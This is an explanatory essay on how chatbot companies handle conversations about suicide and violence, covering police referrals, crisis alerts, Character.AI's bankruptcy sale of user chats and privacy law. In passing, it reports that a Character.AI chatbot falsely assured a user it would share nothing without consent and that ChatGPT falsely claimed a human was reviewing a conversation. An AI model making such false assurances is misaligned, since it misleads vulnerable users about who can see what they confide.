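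In *Community safety report and new protections for teens*, a post dated October 30, 2026, OpenAI said it had "made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026", or a little more than two a day. This is the one relevant number the company has released. IT之家's *OpenAI：ChatGPT可自动终止表现出暴力执念的对话* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, ties the figure to imminent threats of violence. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that OpenAI gave no baseline, so readers can't tell how much the looser criteria raised the number. Bot Mutiny adds that the post gave no breakdown by place or outcome, although it linked to two news stories as examples of referrals that helped.

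Facebook left much the same gap when it counted wellness checks without tracking what happened next. OpenAI plans to publish its first safety report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, and to update it every six months. A count of how many referrals led the police to someone preparing an attack, and how many led to someone only venting, would be more useful than the total number of referrals.

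The October post also announced that ChatGPT will be able to end conversations in which a user fixates on violence, and that OpenAI may temporarily pause the account of someone who keeps returning to the subject. Since July, OpenAI has notified parents when it deactivates a linked teenager's account for breaking its rules on violence. Some of the new limits apply to users of all ages, including a reduction in the detail ChatGPT gives about past mass attacks (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*).

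### Should the same rule cover self-harm?

One could argue from Tumbler Ridge that the looser criteria should also apply to suicidal users. OpenAI knew about a danger, waited for more certainty, and people died. The Raines say something similar about their son. Suicide also kills far more people than mass shootings do, so a rule of reporting only possible shootings ignores most of the deaths that users might mention to a chatbot beforehand.

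The two dangers still call for different thresholds. The earlier formula puts the threshold for acting on a flag at C / (B + C), where B is the good done by a correct response and C the harm done by a mistaken one. That came to about 17 percent in the example of a police visit to a suicidal person. An attack may kill many people. If preventing one does 50 times as much good as a mistaken visit does harm, the threshold falls to

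1 / (50 + 1) ≈ 2 percent.

These values are guesses, but B is very likely larger for a school attack than for one person's suicide. A company that used the right threshold for a school attack in suicide cases too would send the police to many suicidal people who were not about to act.

The looser criteria would also be much less selective if applied to suicidal users. A threat to others can still be unusual without a target, a means or a time. In a suicidal conversation the target is already known, so without a means or a time, what remains is mostly a wish to die, which many people have and never act on. If OpenAI reported one in a thousand of the roughly 1.2 million users who show signs of suicidal planning each week, it would make about 15,600 referrals a quarter, more than 70 times the number it made in the third quarter of 2026.

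Consent also matters, because the people in Tumbler Ridge had not agreed to any risk, had no warning and could not protect themselves, whereas a suicidal person is both the one in danger and the one who would face the police. Someone who thinks adults may never refuse rescue will give this difference little weight, but even they should care whether users are honest with ChatGPT. If potential attackers stop talking to it because it reports them, the world loses a source of warnings, but the attackers lose little that deserves protection. Suicidal people who stop for the same reason may lose help that was working.

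The rules also allow different kinds of notice to the user. OpenAI can warn a suicidal user before it contacts a friend, and the warning may itself help. But warning someone who is planning an attack could lead them to attack sooner or hide.

Ending a conversation and pausing the account may make sense when a user is rehearsing an attack, but it would leave a suicidal user without a listener when they most need one. In both cases, a ban also prevents the company from seeing what the person says unless it finds their next account.

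These arguments still allow OpenAI to call an ambulance when someone is already dying, which is also when crisis lines can most easily justify it. If an adult tells ChatGPT that they have begun an attempt and then stops replying, the danger is already clear, and a message that reaches a friend an hour later could be useless. But OpenAI would have to know where the person was, and its reviewers would have to see the conversation within minutes, so calling an ambulance might help only a few people. In August 2025 the company also planned to offer one-click access to emergency services, which would help users who change their minds and can still press a button.

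The reasonable rule for self-harm therefore has more steps than the rule for violence. The chatbot would first keep talking, offer a crisis line and encourage the user to tell someone. The company would then alert a contact the user chose in advance, or a parent if the user is a child. It would call emergency services last, for an attempt in progress. OpenAI has built most of these steps, but it doesn't call emergency services for adults, and it alerts contacts or parents only for people who have set up those alerts.

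### What other companies do

Meta's referrals to emergency services averaged about 52 a day in 2025, while OpenAI contacts the police about twice a day. The figures cover different dangers and different products, so they don't show which company is more careful. Meta has also announced alerts to parents of teenagers who show signs of distress. It developed its emergency referrals on Facebook, where users were at least posting for other people to read, and it plans to extend them to chatbot conversations.

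The public evidence on Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini is mostly about what users see on the screen. Hepburn, who edits CrisisTalk, tested both along with ChatGPT and Character.AI, a service on which people talk with fictional characters. She used both explicit and indirect suicidal language, and Claude and Gemini consistently gave crisis resources. ChatGPT did so in text but not at first in its voice mode, which offered an outdated hotline number when she asked why it had given her none. These tests came before Trusted Contact and measured whether the user got a number, so they don't show whether anyone at these companies would read the conversation or call for help.

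On Character.AI, it is often unclear whether the user or a fictional character is in danger. The company told Hepburn that its characters were "intended for entertainment and storytelling" and that it worked with outside services to provide mental health resources. It took her several clicks to reach those resources. The company also warns users against relying on a character for professional advice, but the warning appears only if the character's name contains a word such as "therapist", whatever the conversation is about. Reiley rejected the defense that the product is only for fun, since people naturally tell a companion their troubles.

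The same message typed into four apps could therefore lead to a hotline number, a message to a friend, an alert to a parent or, if Meta finishes its system, a call to the emergency services. Some variety is useful while nobody knows which response works best, but users can only choose between the apps if they know how each one responds. Each company could use one sentence of its first reply to a suicidal message to tell users whether anyone else might learn of it, and who.

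## Who may keep, use or sell conversations about distress, 2023 to 2026

A company may keep the record of a conversation about suicide for years, whereas an alert to a friend or parent goes out within hours. Advertisers, engineers, opposing lawyers or a buyer of the company may want the record.

Some services that help people in distress have shared information about them. In June 2023, The Markup, a nonprofit newsroom, reported that more than 30 of 186 local crisis center websites in the 988 network used the Meta Pixel, free code that sends Facebook data on what visitors do. On some sites, this data included clicks on the button to call a crisis line. Facebook didn't receive the calls themselves, but a click on that button suggests that someone was in distress.

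The same year, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, acted against the online therapy company BetterHelp. The FTC said BetterHelp had promised to keep health information private and then gave email addresses and information from its intake questionnaire to Facebook, Snapchat and others for advertising. The FTC's order required BetterHelp to pay $7.8 million and barred it from sharing health data for advertising. BetterHelp admitted no wrongdoing and said the practice was standard in the industry.

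Neither case involved the conversations themselves. The bankruptcy of Character.AI did.

### Character.AI's chats go up for sale

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026. It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). At least seven families had sued it over suicides or other mental health harm, as Smalley (2026) reported in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*.

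The company's assets included the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, including more than 2.1 million registered to minors. Some users had told "therapist" and "physician" characters about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. The chats came with users' profiles, internet addresses and the risk scores Character.AI had given to users it flagged, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026).

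The risk scores may be the most dangerous item on that list. A company that wants to protect its users has good reason to score them, but the scores would also let a buyer find everyone flagged as being in danger without reading any chats.

Character.AI's privacy policy told users, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." It also allowed the company to transfer their information if the business was sold. But Smalley quotes a government filing in which the chatbot told a user that it wouldn't share anything "unless you give the okay". Many users probably asked the chatbot about privacy and never read the policy. As with ChatGPT's false claims that a human was reviewing a conversation, the company had not decided to make this promise, but users had no way to know that.

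Two days after the bankruptcy filing, 39 states and the District of Columbia listed nine conditions for any buyer. These included effective age checks and a ban on using chats for training beyond what users had consented to (Rijo, *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*, 2026). The draft sale contract contained none of the nine conditions, according to *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026).

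On November 14, Character.AI chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, formed the day before, as its opening bidder. The bidder offered $10 million in cash and would receive $350,000 if someone else won. Character.AI asked the court to let it keep the bidder's financial backer secret, Hong (2026) reported in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*. Character.AI later named the backer as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, and the judge then approved Smirks and Pangs as lead bidder, according to Constantin's *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say* (2026).

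By then, 42 attorneys general had objected. They said the buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or honor requests to delete data, and could resell the chats. They asked the court to leave children's chats and other sensitive data out of any sale.

Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. Disney separately won a $20 million license to some of the technology, which did not include the app or the chats. In its announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.ai denied that it was selling user data "to a data buyer". It said that the data would move with the platform so that people could keep their characters and chat histories, but that no under-18 users' accounts or data would transfer. The court scheduled the sale hearing for December 7 and 8, and the judge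 had not ruled as of December 5.

The company's defense is partly convincing. A buyer needs the chats to run the service, and some users would be upset to lose conversations they had kept up for months. But the buyer will also need money. If the platform keeps losing money as fast as it did before the bankruptcy, the losses will exceed the cash price within about three months, so the buyer's good intentions in December are weak protection. The Consumer Federation of America warned the court that advertising technology firms and data brokers could exploit the chats, according to Rijo's *What the therapist bot heard* (2026).

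The promise about minors is valuable, but it depends on knowing who is under 18, and the states argue that Character.AI may have classified many children's data as adult data. If one in ten of the roughly 19 million other American accounts belonged to a child, the sale would include about 1.9 million children's accounts, nearly as many as it leaves out. The announcement also doesn't explain what happens to the chats of someone who described suicidal thoughts at 16 and has since turned 18. The states want to exclude chats that users wrote as minors, whatever their age now.

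The buyer is also getting models that Character.AI trained on users' chats. As with Loris, deleting the chats would not undo that training (Jones, 2026, *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*).

### How bankruptcy law treats a privacy promise

American bankruptcy law is designed to raise as much money as possible for a failed company's creditors. A customer list can be sold like any other asset unless a rule restricts the sale. Congress added such a rule in 2005, after the toy retailer Toysmart tried to sell its customer list despite promising never to share it. A Disney subsidiary that owned most of Toysmart paid $50,000 to have the list destroyed.

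The rule, section 363(b)(1) of the Bankruptcy Code, works roughly as follows:

1. The court looks at the privacy policy in effect on the day the company filed for bankruptcy.
2. If the policy doesn't prohibit transferring personal information to outsiders, this rule doesn't restrict the sale.
3. If the policy does prohibit it, the sale must be consistent with the policy, or the court must bring in a consumer privacy ombudsman and hold a hearing.
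4. After that hearing, the court can approve an inconsistent sale only if nobody has shown that it would violate other laws.

Character.AI argued that its case ended at the second step, because its policy allowed transfers in a sale. The U.S. Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases, called the policy "ambiguous". The Trustee noted that the company had updated it on July 1, 2026, while looking for a buyer, and asked what the company had told users in earlier versions.

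A user who confided in an AI character in 2024 relied, at most, on the privacy policy in force then, but the bankruptcy rule uses the policy in force when the company files for bankruptcy. A company that expects financial trouble can rewrite its policy before it files. Congress could fix this weakness by applying whichever version protected the user better.

The attorneys general argue that the sale would break other laws even if the policy allows it. Their weakest argument is probably the one based on the promise not to sell information "for monetary consideration". California's privacy law does not count a transfer of data as a sale when the buyer is taking over a business in bankruptcy and follows the law's rules. A court might therefore decide that exchanging the chats for millions of dollars was not selling them, although a user would reasonably think it was. The states have a stronger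 argument about children under 13, because federal law generally requires a parent's verified permission before a company shares a child's information.

The Bankruptcy Code's definition of "personally identifiable information" may not clearly cover a conversation about distress. It lists items such as a name, home address, email address and phone number, along with other information that could be used to identify or contact the person. A confession of suicidal thoughts may not be enough by itself to do either. The law could therefore protect a user's email address more clearly than the conversation attached to it.

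A consumer privacy ombudsman is an independent person who advises a bankruptcy judge on how much privacy consumers would lose or gain from a sale, and how to reduce the losses. *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) explains that the ombudsman must be appointed at least seven days before the hearing. On October 30, the judge encouraged Character.AI to accept an ombudsman but did not require it to. The court later ordered an appointment, and the Trustee chose Lucy Thomson, a data privacy expert. Her review covers any proposed sale of accounts, chats, sensitive information or AI-related assets, according to Nguyen's *Keeping Kids Safe* (2026).

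An ombudsman can recommend conditions but can't impose them. Thomson also had very little time to examine a company with 21 million American accounts and several AI models, because the hearing was less than three weeks after her appointment on November 18. According to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, she and the Trustee dropped their objections to the lead bidder once they knew who backed it. Those objections concerned the bidder's role in the auction, so dropping them did not settle what should happen to the chats.

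A ruling could matter for other companies too. TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* notes that many AI startups hold large stores of conversations and are losing money. Crisis Text Line at least kept control of the data it licensed to Loris. A bankrupt company has no continuing role after a sale, so any limit on the data's use has to be in the contract, the court's order or the law.

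### What companies do with conversations every day

Chatbot companies' ordinary data practices affect far more people than bankruptcies do. Character.AI let only users in the UK and European Union opt out of training. As of early 2026, OpenAI and Google used consumer conversations with ChatGPT and Gemini for training unless the user switched this off. According to TechSpot, Google no longer makes people give up their chat history to opt out. In August 2025, Anthropic asked Claude's users to choose whether to allow training, in a pop-up window with the switch already set to on.

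These default settings matter because people rarely change them, and someone who opens a chatbot in despair is especially unlikely to look for them. Training on conversations about distress might help a model respond better to other people. The model might also reproduce details from those conversations, though this is less likely for details that appear only once in a huge dataset. A company could get most of the benefit by asking for permission, or by paying clinicians to write examples, as OpenAI did.

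A user's choice about training can also determine how long a company keeps a conversation. Under its 2025 terms, Anthropic kept conversations for up to five years if users allowed training and for 30 days if they did not, with longer periods for conversations flagged as breaking its rules. OpenAI said that it normally removed deleted chats within 30 days. Google kept Gemini chats that human reviewers had seen for up to three years, even if the user deleted them. Those reviewers were checking quality, not deciding whether to alert someone.

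Advertising creates a more direct conflict of interest. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test ads in ChatGPT, it said they would not appear near sensitive topics such as mental health or be shown to users it believed were under 18. It also said it would not sell users' data to advertisers. In December 2025, Meta began using conversations with its chatbot to personalize ads, but said it would not use topics such as health.

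These limits are sensible, but they depend on software recognizing the topic. That is easy when a user writes that they want to die, but much harder when the only hint is a question about how to find a new home for a dog. An advertisement for a pet adoption site would then look like ordinary targeting. Outside researchers could test how well the limits work by running simulated conversations with hints of a crisis and recording which advertisements follow.

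Lawsuits can override all of these settings. In May 2025, during a copyright case brought by The New York Times and others, a federal court ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The order's continuing requirement ended that September. The court later told OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI has estimated that 0.05 percent of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If that rate applied to this sample, and each conversation contained only one user message, it would include

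20,000,000 × 0.0005 = 10,000

such messages. The real number is probably higher, because most conversations contain more. The lawyers were looking for copied news articles and had to keep the material confidential, so the danger to any one person was small. But nobody who had deleted a conversation about suicide could have expected a newspaper's lawsuit to preserve it.

American courts recognize a privilege that usually keeps conversations between patients and licensed therapists out of evidence. The privilege doesn't ordinarily cover conversations with a chatbot, but Sam Altman argued in 2025 that they should have similar protection. The idea has merit for users, but a broad privilege could also help OpenAI withhold evidence from the families who are suing it. A privilege that belonged to the user, or to the family after the user's death, would avoid that problem.

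### Which health-privacy laws apply

Many people assume that the law protects whatever they reveal about their health. In the United States, it mostly depends on who is listening.

| Law | Whom it covers | What it means for a conversation about suicide |
|---|---|---|
| HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law | Most health care providers, insurers and their contractors | Usually nothing, if the user is talking to a consumer chatbot |
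| FTC Act | Most businesses | The company must not deceive users about privacy, but it need not promise much |
| Children's Online Privacy Protection Act | Services aimed at children under 13, or that know a user is under 13 | A parent must agree before the service collects or shares the child's data |
| Washington's My Health My Data Act | Companies handling health data of people in Washington State | Selling the data requires the person's signed authorization |
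| Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots | Chatbots that offer therapy, or seem to a reasonable person to offer it | The supplier may not sell or share identifiable health information or the user's messages, with narrow exceptions |

HIPAA would apply if a hospital gave its patients a chatbot, but not if the same patients opened ChatGPT at home, even if they typed the same words. The FTC can fill part of this gap, as it did with BetterHelp, but it usually has to show a broken promise or an unfair practice, so a company that promises little is at less risk of FTC action.

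Utah's law is the closest to what many users would expect, and it also limits the use of their messages to target advertisements. But it was written for therapy chatbots. It may not cover a general chatbot whose maker says it isn't a therapist, even though many people discuss suicide with general chatbots. A Character.AI "therapist" is a harder case, because the company called its characters entertainment, but a reasonable person might well have believed that this one offered therapy.

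Another gap in the laws is that Washington's act, like California's privacy law, doesn't count a transfer to a new owner in bankruptcy as a sale if the new owner follows the same rules. This is reasonable when a hospital changes hands, because patients still need their records. But for a chatbot, a ban on selling conversations may not stop someone from buying the company to get them.

### Why safety work needs the records

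The safety measures that critics demand depend on records, and different measures need different records for different lengths of time. That conflicts with the simplest protection, which would be to delete every conversation quickly so that it can't later be sold, leaked or subpoenaed.

A reviewer deciding whether to alert a user's friend needs that person's recent messages for a few hours. Checking whether a company's alarms are usually right also takes surprisingly little data. In the earlier example, 12 percent of flags were correct. Estimating that share to within one percentage point, with 95 percent confidence, takes a random sample of

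n = 1.96² × 0.12 × 0.88 / 0.01² ≈ 4,060

flagged users, out of 9.1 million a week.

Finding the people the software missed is much harder. The detector in that example missed 120,000 people among about 791 million users it had not flagged. Reviewers would have to check roughly 6,600 unflagged users to find one missed case, or about 660,000 to find a hundred. Nearly all of these users would have been discussing everyday subjects such as recipes or homework, and none would have reason to expect a safety reviewer to read their messages. Safety and privacy conflict here because a company can't learn how many people it fails without intruding on many others who are fine.

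The company can reduce the intrusion. Software could search the unflagged conversations first and pass only the doubtful ones to people, although it might miss the same cases as the detector. Better still, the company could ask users to volunteer their conversations for review. Volunteers would differ from other users, so the estimated miss rate would be biased, but it would be more useful than no estimate.

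Investigating a death requires the full history of one account, perhaps years later. Rottenberg's family learned what she had been going through because her conversations still existed, and the Raines' case rests partly on the number of messages that OpenAI's own software flagged. Deleting every conversation after 30 days would protect users' privacy from strangers, but it would also destroy evidence of companies' failures. Users, or family members with proper authority, should be able to obtain a copy before the conversations are deleted.

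### Which remedies would help

Storing sensitive conversations separately reduces the number of employees and systems that can reach them. In January 2026, OpenAI announced a separate health section of ChatGPT whose conversations would not train its main models, which shows that separation is practical. But users have to choose the health section, and a person in crisis will usually type into whatever window is already open. A company could move such conversations automatically, but it would have to detect them first, and the separate store would then contain its most sensitive records. That store would need stricter access limits and earlier deletion than the company's other conversation records.

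A company could also promise to use risk scores and flagged conversations only to protect users and test its safeguards, never for advertising or general training. Removing names is not an adequate substitute, since a long conversation can identify someone much as a texter's story can. Because the promise may not survive the company's sale or failure, it should say that it binds any future owner and that nobody may transfer these records without the user's consent. Under the bankruptcy rule, that wording would make a sale much harder to approve. It would be more effective if lawmakers required it, because a struggling company could otherwise change it.

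Asking users would work especially well in a sale like Character.AI's. A policy analyst at the Center for Democracy and Technology told Smalley that customers should at least have to opt in. The buyer could ask people the next time they log in and delete the chats of anyone who hasn't agreed within, say, 90 days. Anyone who values their conversations could keep them by agreeing, and people who never return have little use for theirs. This would cost creditors relatively little. The $32 million bid also covered the brand, the app and the models, but even if all of it had been for adults' American accounts, it would come to about $1.70 per account.

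Companies sometimes have to delete models as well as data. Jones cites two cases in which the FTC ordered this, one against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, which had collected children's information through its Kurbo program, and one against Everalbum, a photo app that had used people's faces. Destroying a chatbot's model is severe because it could end a service for millions of people whose data the company used properly. Character.AI told its proposed buyer that it had records of which training data and consents applied to each model. The ombudsman or an outside expert should check these records before anyone decides whether to destroy a model, since retraining one model may be enough.

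Independent ethics review is the least developed of these remedies for chatbots. An AI company's ethics committee would need the authority that Crisis Text Line's committee lacked, and it would have to review product training and any proposed sale. It should also review the safety team's requests, because a good purpose doesn't by itself justify reading 660,000 people's conversations. The resulting delay would be worthwhile for a new advertising product, but an urgent fix to a chatbot that is failing suicidal users shouldn't have to wait a month for a meeting. In urgent cases, the committee would need to let the safety team act first and review the decision within days.
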